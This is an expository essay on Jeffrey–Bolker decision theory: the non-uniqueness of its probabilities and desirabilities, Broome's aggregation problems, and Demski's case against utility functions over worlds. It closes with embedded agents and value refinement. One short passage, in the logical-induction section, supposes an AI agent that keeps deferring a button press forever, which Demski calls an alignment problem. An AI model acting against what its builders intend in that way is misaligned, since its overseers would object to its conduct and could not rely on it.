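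Other theories exclude unbounded utilities because of the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. If the prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, each possible length of the game adds 1 to its expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Constructing the game involves attaching prizes to odds of our own choosing. Bolker's agent never has to rank such gambles, so Broome sees no reason to forbid unbounded desirability. Joyce disagrees, and considers the paradox a compelling reason never to have unbounded preferences. Broome himself does not rely much on unbounded preferences. He notes that an agent who has them can have no best or worst proposition, but that lacking a best and worst proposition isn't enough to make preferences unbounded, and he finds Jeffrey's own test for unboundedness opaque.

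Some probabilities stay fixed even when desirability is bounded. If a proposition is as desirable as the certain one, its U is 0, so the factor 1 + cU is 1 and its probability can't change. L-world and R-world therefore each keep a probability of 0.5 in the example. More generally, the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Bolker's impartiality axiom concerns comparisons of probability between equally desirable propositions.

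Samet and Schmeidler show that in their version of the theory, which has a finite list of outcomes, preferences fix the probabilities within each outcome but not the outcomes' overall weights. The possible weights range from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. One of their examples applies to Eve, who is waiting to hear from the journal. Suppose she thinks rejection, revision and acceptance equally probable, and gives them utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The same preferences fit a more optimistic Eve with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1. The optimist thinks acceptance more likely but would gain less by moving from revision to acceptance. Given Eve's preferences, her probabilities determine her utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and her utilities determine her probabilities.

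### Whether the looseness matters

Which pair we attribute to an agent can matter if she is a causal decision theorist, but not if she follows Jeffrey's original rule, which depends only on her ranking. Suppose the left path is now worth 0.2 in either world, while the right path is worth 1.2 in L-world and −1.6 in R-world, and all four combinations still have a probability of 0.25. The traveller has no influence over which world she is in, so a causal theorist weights the desirabilities by the worlds' unconditional probabilities. This gives 0.2 for left and −0.2 for right.

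Under the same change as before, L-world's probability becomes 0.325, the left path is worth 0.22 in either world, and the right path is worth 3 in L-world and −0.89 in R-world. The causal calculation still gives 0.22 for left but now gives 0.975 − 0.6 = 0.375 for right. It therefore now favours right, even though the ranking of propositions is unchanged. If that ranking is all we know about the traveller, we can't use causal decision theory to determine which path she should take.

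According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey say that other theories fix the numbers more tightly because they start with more preferences. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the traveller reaches the city or meets the bandits. By her original numbers, this gamble is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as the certain proposition. By the new ones, it is worth (2 − 0.67)/2 = 0.67, the same as the village. We could therefore tell which numbers are hers by whether she ranks the gamble equal to the certain proposition or to the village.

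Asking her about an ordinary coin toss would not help. The proposition "the coin lands heads and I reach the city, or it lands tails and I meet the bandits" has a desirability of 0 on both sets of numbers, because its desirability depends on how probable she thinks the city and the bandits are. To help, the gamble has to replace those probabilities with the coin's, so Broome's objection to imaginary causal powers applies to it.

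Demski goes further and says that axioms like Savage's are "cheating" when they rule out the rotation. This is partly right, because Savage's probabilities are unique only if we have already decided which outcomes are equally good in every state. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely, and would value a prize twice as much if it rained, makes the same bets as someone who thinks rain is two-thirds likely and values the prize equally in any weather. If we treat the prize as a constant outcome, Savage's theory assigns both people a two-thirds probability of rain.

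Nesov and Demski also suggest that probability partly measures how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world, because we can trade probability against desirability. But the theorem shows only that an agent's ranking of propositions doesn't determine her probabilities. Something else about her might, such as her evidence about which world she is in.

### Adding beliefs or conditionals

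Joyce takes this view. He gives the agent a confidence ranking in addition to her preferences, which orders propositions by how sure she is of them. Her preferences settle part of this ranking, because if A is more probable than B in every pair of probability and desirability that fits them, she has to be more confident of A. But some pairs that fit the traveller's preferences make the city more probable than the bandits, and others make it less probable. Her preferences therefore allow her to be more confident that she will reach the city than that she will meet the bandits, and also more confident that she *won't* reach the city than that she won't meet the bandits. No probability fits both comparisons, but together they violate none of Bolker's axioms, which concern only preferences.

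Joyce rejects the reply that a rational agent has no beliefs beyond those her preferences reveal, because her ability to hold beliefs would then depend on how strongly she felt about things. On that view, the traveller could compare the probabilities of the city and the bandits if her desirabilities were unbounded, but not if her feelings were more moderate. Joyce says that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely and regard some things as evidence for others. Someone indifferent between all propositions has preferences that fit every probability equally well. Jeffrey credited Isaac Levi with first pointing out that belief doesn't depend on strength of desire.

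Joyce does not think we should switch to a theory with unique probabilities, and he calls the uniqueness such theories provide mostly "smoke and mirrors". These theories compare the probabilities of any X and Y by finding two prospects. The first must be exactly as good if X is true as the second is if Y is true, and exactly as good if X is false as the second is if Y is false. When X is very good and Y very bad, there may be no plausible prospects of this kind.

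His solution is to add axioms for the confidence ranking. The agent can compare any two propositions, her comparisons are transitive, and she is at least as confident of the certain proposition as of the impossible one. If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, she is at least as confident of "X or Z" as of "Y or Z" exactly when she is at least as confident of X as of Y. Villegas proved in 1964 that these conditions, together with continuity and endless divisibility, determine a single probability. If that probability also fits her preferences, c must be 0, and only the zero and unit of desirability are left to choose. This solution no longer derives the laws of probability from rational preference alone, as Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage hoped to do. That doesn't seem a great loss for Bolker's theory, since we can't easily motivate the impartiality axiom without assuming something about belief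 anyway.

The philosopher Richard Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, kept to preferences but let the agent rank conditional sentences as well. He proved that her preferences then determine a unique probability, and a desirability that is unique apart from its zero and unit. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the approach to cover Savage's acts, which he treats as combinations of conditionals. If the certain proposition has a desirability of 0, his rule for "if X then Y" is

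Des(if X then Y) = P(X) × [Des(X and Y) − Des(X)].

We can apply this to "if this is L-world, I take the left path" in the original example. L-world has probability 0.5 and desirability 0 on either set of numbers. The conditional is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on the original numbers, the same as the village. On the new numbers it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, more than the village's 0.67. So we can tell the two sets apart by asking whether she prefers the conditional to the village, without having to imagine a coin with unusual powers.

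This approach also needs extra assumptions. Bradley assumes Adams's thesis, under which the agent's confidence in "if X then Y" is the probability of Y given X. Lewis and others proved that this can't hold in general if conditionals obey the ordinary laws of Boolean algebra and have ordinary probabilities, so Bradley gives conditionals a weaker logic. He also needs propositions that behave like fair coins, and he assumes that some further circumstance could always cancel out the difference in desirability between two propositions. He admits that this last condition is far from weak. His axioms also include a version of independence, which Bolker did not need. But Bradley doesn't need impartiality, and his axioms rely less on expected utility for their justification.

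### Combining several people's preferences

Broome found that this lack of uniqueness causes trouble when we try to combine several people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi had proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences and society's all satisfy expected utility theory, and society never overrides a unanimous preference, then we can write society's utility as the sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi assumed known probabilities. Later proofs allow for people having different probabilities, but first show that the assumptions force everyone's probabilities to be the same.

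Broome found the theorem harder to prove in Bolker's theory, although he had expected it to be easier because there are more scales to choose from when looking for a sum. In one of his counterexamples, two people agree that four cases are equally probable.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's desirability | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person's desirability | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
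| Society's desirability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Society's probability | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If a proposition has a desirability of x for the first person and y for the second, its desirability for society is 2(x + y)/(4 + x − y). This rises with both x and y for values from −1 to 1, so society prefers one proposition to another whenever both people do. But society disagrees with both people about the probabilities of cases 2 and 4. We can transform the probabilities and desirabilities so that society agrees with either person about the probabilities, or so that the two people agree with each other, but no transformation makes all three agree, so society's desirability is not a sum of theirs on any permitted scale.

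To rule out such cases, Broome needs two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone's preferences are unbounded, which he thinks would be a large coincidence. The second is that, for any proposition and any person, some other proposition is just as good or bad for that person, while everyone else is indifferent between it and the proposition that is certain to be true. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, for example, so there would have to be something just as bad for one person that everyone else is indifferent to.

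Broome suspects that Harsanyi's result looks more secure in other theories because they require preferences over gambles that could never happen. Perhaps society has to add up utilities only because we insist that it respect unanimous preferences about those gambles too. He has more confidence in a version about what is good for people instead of what they prefer. He argues that the goodness of uncertain prospects already presupposes probabilities that are the same for everyone. If so, the theorem holds in Bolker's theory without either of the strong assumptions.

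## The case against utility functions over worlds, and other uses in the study of AI agents

Bolker's agent assigns desirabilities to propositions and never has to evaluate a complete world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues from this that a rational agent need not have a utility function over worlds. He calls the argument orthodox because it keeps probabilities and expected values. He rejects only a set of further assumptions, which he calls reductive utility. He thinks these assumptions are common, though he had never seen anyone defend them in writing.

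### Reductive utility

The view has three tenets.

1. An agent's beliefs are about which world is actual, and each world is a complete physical state of the universe.
2. Her preferences come from a utility function, which gives every world a number.
3. The utility function is computable.

The first tenet is that facts about some basic stuff, such as the positions and momentums of particles, settle everything else. The second implies that someone who knew all these facts could not be uncertain about value. If the agent cares about beauty, her utility function has to determine how beautiful an arrangement of quarks is.

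For the third tenet, suppose we write each world as an infinite string of 0s and 1s that records which basic statements are true. The utility function is computable if some program can read the string and, after finitely many steps, print the world's utility to any desired accuracy. This seems a modest requirement, since an agent who chooses by her utility function must presumably be able to calculate it.

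Demski shows that requiring a utility function over worlds to be computable excludes some simple preferences. Suppose you get 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. We can write a history as an infinite string with one digit per day, which is 1 on the day you press and 0 otherwise. Given a string of all 0s, a program would have to print roughly −10 after reading some finite number of digits, say a million. But it would print the same for a history in which you press on day 1,000,001, which is worth 10, so no program can compute this utility function.

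A defender of reductive utility may welcome excluding such preferences, because they can leave an agent with no best plan. If pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, waiting one more day is always slightly better than pressing it now, yet never pressing it is the worst outcome. Demski would still allow these preferences, because he doesn't want a theory of rationality to rule out preferences that people may actually have.

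### Expectations without worlds

Demski's alternative starts from whatever the agent can think about. Propositions about tables and chairs have the same standing as propositions about quarks, and the agent infers both from experience. It assigns desirabilities directly to these propositions instead of calculating them from the utilities of worlds, though the desirabilities must still satisfy Jeffrey's formula. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

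On this view, the agent only has to be able to compute how her expectations change as she learns more. In the button example, suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to never pressing (Demski uses 0.5) and spreads the other 0.9 over the days, halving it each time: 0.45 for the first day, 0.225 for the second, and so on. Her expectation at the start is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, a probability of 0.1125 is left for pressing later, against 0.1 for never pressing, so her expectation is

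10 × (0.1125 − 0.1) / (0.1125 + 0.1) ≈ 0.6.

It falls to −2.8 after four days and to −9.8 after ten. A few lines of code can calculate this, although no program can compute the utility of an endless history.

The example also satisfies Bolker's continuity condition. As n grows, "no press in the first n days" approaches "no press ever", and its desirability approaches −10. The desirabilities converge because a press after a very long wait is so improbable, even though the utility function jumps between histories that agree for a million days.

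Demski notes that an agent with these desirabilities would press the button immediately, since that is worth 10 for certain. He offers the example only to show that updating can be easy when the utility function is uncomputable.

### Why Demski prefers logical induction

Bolker's axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one time and don't cover how those preferences should change. The axioms also require her ranking to respect every logical relation between propositions, which is more than any computer can check. Demski therefore prefers to build on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. The agent can revise them however she likes, as long as they are not too easy to exploit with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee her a loss. Utility then becomes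 one more uncertain quantity that she estimates and revises, and her estimates need not be based on any function from worlds to numbers.

Logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about whether a process will go on forever. If waiting has some benefit, the agent may therefore believe each day that she will press the button later, and never press it, even though her beliefs are coherent. Demski counts this as an alignment problem because the people who built such a system might object strongly to what it did. He hoped to find a kind of feedback that would correct it.

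### The reviewer's objections

In a long review posted under Demski's essay, the reviewer agrees that an agent's preferences shouldn't be defined in terms of fundamental physics, because the agent would have to redefine them whenever her theory of physics changed. But the reviewer thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework provides only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions or how their desirabilities change when she observes something.

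The complaint about language is fair, because Bolker's axioms take the algebra as given. They don't specify how a proposition about quarks should enter the algebra of someone who has never heard of quarks. The complaint about updating is only partly fair. If the agent learns that E is true, the natural new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E", and this works whenever A and E were already in her algebra.

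The reviewer also denies that changes in physics force us to give up utility functions. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops a theory in which each of an agent's hypotheses can describe physical states in its own way. The hypotheses also cover computations, and the theory determines which computations the physical universe runs. The agent can then have a utility function that doesn't depend on any one description of physics. The reviewer acknowledges two drawbacks of the theory, which replaces ordinary expectations with a more cautious kind and restricts the preferences an agent can have. But one working example is enough to show that we can keep utility functions when physics changes.

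The reviewer's remaining objection concerns the button. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, by tossing a coin for each digit, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day by running every program that could halt by then. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and is uncomputable. If the agent's utility is 10 when the button is ever pressed and −10 when it never is, its expectation is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which is uncomputable too. Attaching expectations to propositions therefore avoids uncomputability for some probabilities but not for others.

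This is a bigger problem for Bolker's axioms than for logical induction. Bolker's probabilities are countably additive, so the probability of an eventual press must equal the sum over all the days, which is Ω. An agent whose probabilities were only finitely additive could assign an eventual press any probability from Ω to 1, including 1, which is easy to compute. If she chose 1, she would be certain that a press was still to come however long she waited, much like the agent who procrastinates forever.

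Demski partly conceded when another reader asked why computability mattered to the argument. He replied that he had wanted to make three points and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". The points were that beliefs can be defined directly on propositions, that utility can be too, and that if utility is a coherent set of expectations about propositions, it is no longer strange for the underlying function on worlds to be uncomputable. The random program is an objection only to the third point, and only to the suggestion that such cases are easy to handle.

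### Recovering worlds from propositions

Even if an agent starts from propositions, we can construct worlds for her. We can assign true or false to every proposition in her algebra in any way that respects "and", "or" and "not". Each such assignment, which we can call a point, describes a world as completely as her propositions allow. By Stone's representation theorem, every Boolean algebra has the same structure as a collection of sets of such points, where each proposition corresponds to the set of points that make it true.

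Her probability μ and signed measure ν then become measures on the points. Since anything with a probability of 0 also has a ν of 0, we can apply the Radon–Nikodym theorem. It provides a function u on the points such that

Des(A) = (1/μ(A)) ∫ u dμ, with the integral taken over A.

In other words, the desirability of A is the average of u over the points in A, weighted by probability. Anyone who satisfies Bolker's axioms therefore ranks propositions as if she had a utility function over worlds of a kind. In the button example, u is 10 at every point where she presses the button and −10 at every other point. (Strictly, we have to add further detail to the histories, such as the weather each day, because Bolker's algebra is atomless.)

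These points settle only the questions that the agent can formulate, so they are not the worlds of reductive utility. If she has no propositions about quarks, for example, they leave the quarks open. Each point has probability 0, so we could change u at any one of them without affecting any desirability. The proof that the points exist relies on a form of the axiom of choice and gives no general method for writing one down. The function u may also be uncomputable, as it is here. Even if we ignore changes at individual points, her preferences don't determine a unique utility function, because a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation changes u together with the probabilities.

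Demski's argument is therefore about what is basic and what an agent has to evaluate, not about which preferences we can represent. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, a blog post, similarly treats the technical difference between Jeffrey's and Savage's theories as unimportant, as long as Savage's outcomes include everything the agent may care about. It reads Jeffrey as assigning probabilities and desirabilities over possible worlds. But what an agent has to evaluate matters a good deal to someone designing one, because a computer can store and revise expectations about a limited stock of propositions but can't evaluate a utility function that no program computes.

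### Agents who are part of the world they model

An AI system is a physical object in the world it reasons about, and it may need to predict its own acts and beliefs. Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein argue in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, posted in February 2025, that Jeffrey's framework suits such agents better than Savage's. They require a model to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about herself (richness), and to leave out whatever she thinks impossible (austerity).

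Savage's framework meets neither requirement, since his agent has no probabilities for her own acts and has to rank impossible ones. Jeffrey's algebra can include an agent's acts and even her future beliefs, such as "I will be 70% confident of rain tomorrow", and it can omit anything she rules out. One commenter replied that Savage's framework can be rich too if we stretch the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence". That may be so, but it still wouldn't be austere, because Savage's agent would still have to rank impossible acts.

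The three authors recommend only a framework for representing beliefs and desires, which an agent can combine with either Jeffrey's original decision rule or a causal one. AI researchers face the same choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) models learning agents that are part of the universe they predict and that forecast their own actions as well as their future observations. These agents estimate the consequences of an action by conditioning on it, so the action can change their beliefs about which universe they are in. In the causal alternative, only observations change those beliefs.

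A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* pointed out that austerity causes trouble with counterfactuals. If an agent knows that she took the left path, "I take the right path" is now impossible and drops out of her algebra, so she can't ask what would have happened if she had taken it. The reply was that many such thoughts are really about the future. Suppose you repeatedly choose between two rooms, one with $100 in it and the other empty, and see afterwards what was in both. If the money tends to stay in the same room, "I should have entered room B" is useful advice for the next choice.

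The commenter was more worried about counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor foresaw that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, heads is impossible and an austere algebra omits it, so paying looks like a pure loss. The account of the two rooms doesn't help here, since you may never meet the predictor again. An agent could adopt the policy before the toss, when both results are still possible, but she would need something outside the framework to make her keep to it.

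Another commenter tested richness with a puzzle about the word "today". For seven days you choose between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and you forget each choice overnight. On the first day the money is placed at random. After that, it is always in the envelope you didn't choose the day before. You can't randomise, so you make the same choice every day and can win only on the first. If you are 50% confident each day that the money is in your envelope, you expect to win $350 in total, but the true average is $50. If you become confident that it is in the other envelope, you switch, and then the money is nearly always in the one you left. The commenter concluded that "today the money is in envelope 1" has no proper probability. The authors replied that "today" needs a precise meaning, and that richness only requires a model to include whatever beliefs the agent has, accurate or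 not. This answers the objection to richness, but the agent still has no stable belief to act on.

We could do without Bolker's theorem by assuming the laws of probability and Jeffrey's desirability formula, instead of deriving them from axioms about preference. This is reasonable for someone building an agent, who can write the probabilities into its design. The lack of uniqueness is then harmless, because nobody has to infer the probabilities from preferences. But this approach doesn't explain why an agent's preferences should fit the formula, and it doesn't help someone who can observe only what an existing system prefers.

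### Refining one's own values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use the framework to study agents who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange that both want. Each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and whatever one gains the other loses. Then they think about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than an ordinary split.

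The authors model this as splitting an act A into two more specific acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Before reflecting, the agent doesn't know how good each will turn out to be, but she has probabilities for the possible results. Their refinement reflection principle requires the present desirability of A to equal its expected desirability after reflection:

Des(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where u₁ and u₂ are the desirabilities of the two specific acts and q is the probability of the first given A. She therefore can't expect reflection to make A look better or worse on average. Their main theorem is that if A is her best option now, and she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, the expected value of her best option after reflection is strictly higher than its value now.

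Suppose the arborist gives dividing the orange a desirability of 5 and fighting a desirability of 3. She thinks it equally likely that she will find on reflection that the two ways of dividing are worth 8 and 4, or 4 and 4, and q is 0.5 in both cases. The averages are 6 and 4, so the principle holds. After reflecting she can pick the better way, which is worth 8 in one case and 4 in the other, or 6 on average. Reflection is therefore worth 1 to her, and she should do it if its disutility is less than 1. London and Mohseni also prove that when each further refinement is worth less than the one before, she should continue until the expected gain is less than the disutility.

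The gain comes from being able to choose between the specific acts. Jeffrey's algebra also lets the agent split "I divide the orange" according to whether it rains tomorrow, but that gives her no new option. The theorem therefore needs a judgment about what she controls, which the algebra doesn't supply. Herrmann makes the related point that the framework in general needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over anything.

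Reflection can also help when two agents are in conflict. London and Mohseni consider a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and let one player refine an act. If both players think the refinement might reveal something other than pure conflict, the expected total payoff in the new game's best equilibrium rises from zero to a positive amount. It rises because they sometimes both prefer the same version of the act, and the other version is then no longer played. The result does not apply to chess, where the rules guarantee that one side's win is the other's loss. In bargaining over something with two separable parts, such as seeds and rind, both sides expect to gain if they might value the parts differently. If each side wants only one part, and they want different parts, both payoffs double.

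A footnote in the paper gives a narrower uniqueness result than the one Bolker proved. It allows only a new zero and unit for desirability, with a compensating rescaling of probability, which leaves out the rotations. The omitted rotations matter for the reflection principle. If we change each of the arborist's desirabilities from U to U/(1 + 0.1U), assuming that nothing in her algebra is bad enough to rule this out, dividing the orange is worth 5/1.5 = 3.33. The two possible values after reflection, 6 and 4, become 3.75 and 2.86, which average 3.30. The principle holds on the first scale and fails on the second, although her ranking of propositions is the same. If the two ways of dividing were almost equally good, reflection would appear slightly harmful on the second scale.

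The discrepancy arises because London and Mohseni keep the agent's probabilities for the results of reflection in a separate space, which the rotation doesn't affect. If "reflection shows that dividing is worth 6" were a proposition in her algebra, the rotation would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.533, and the average would again be 3.33. The principle would hold on every permitted scale if her beliefs about her own future values belonged to the same algebra as everything else.
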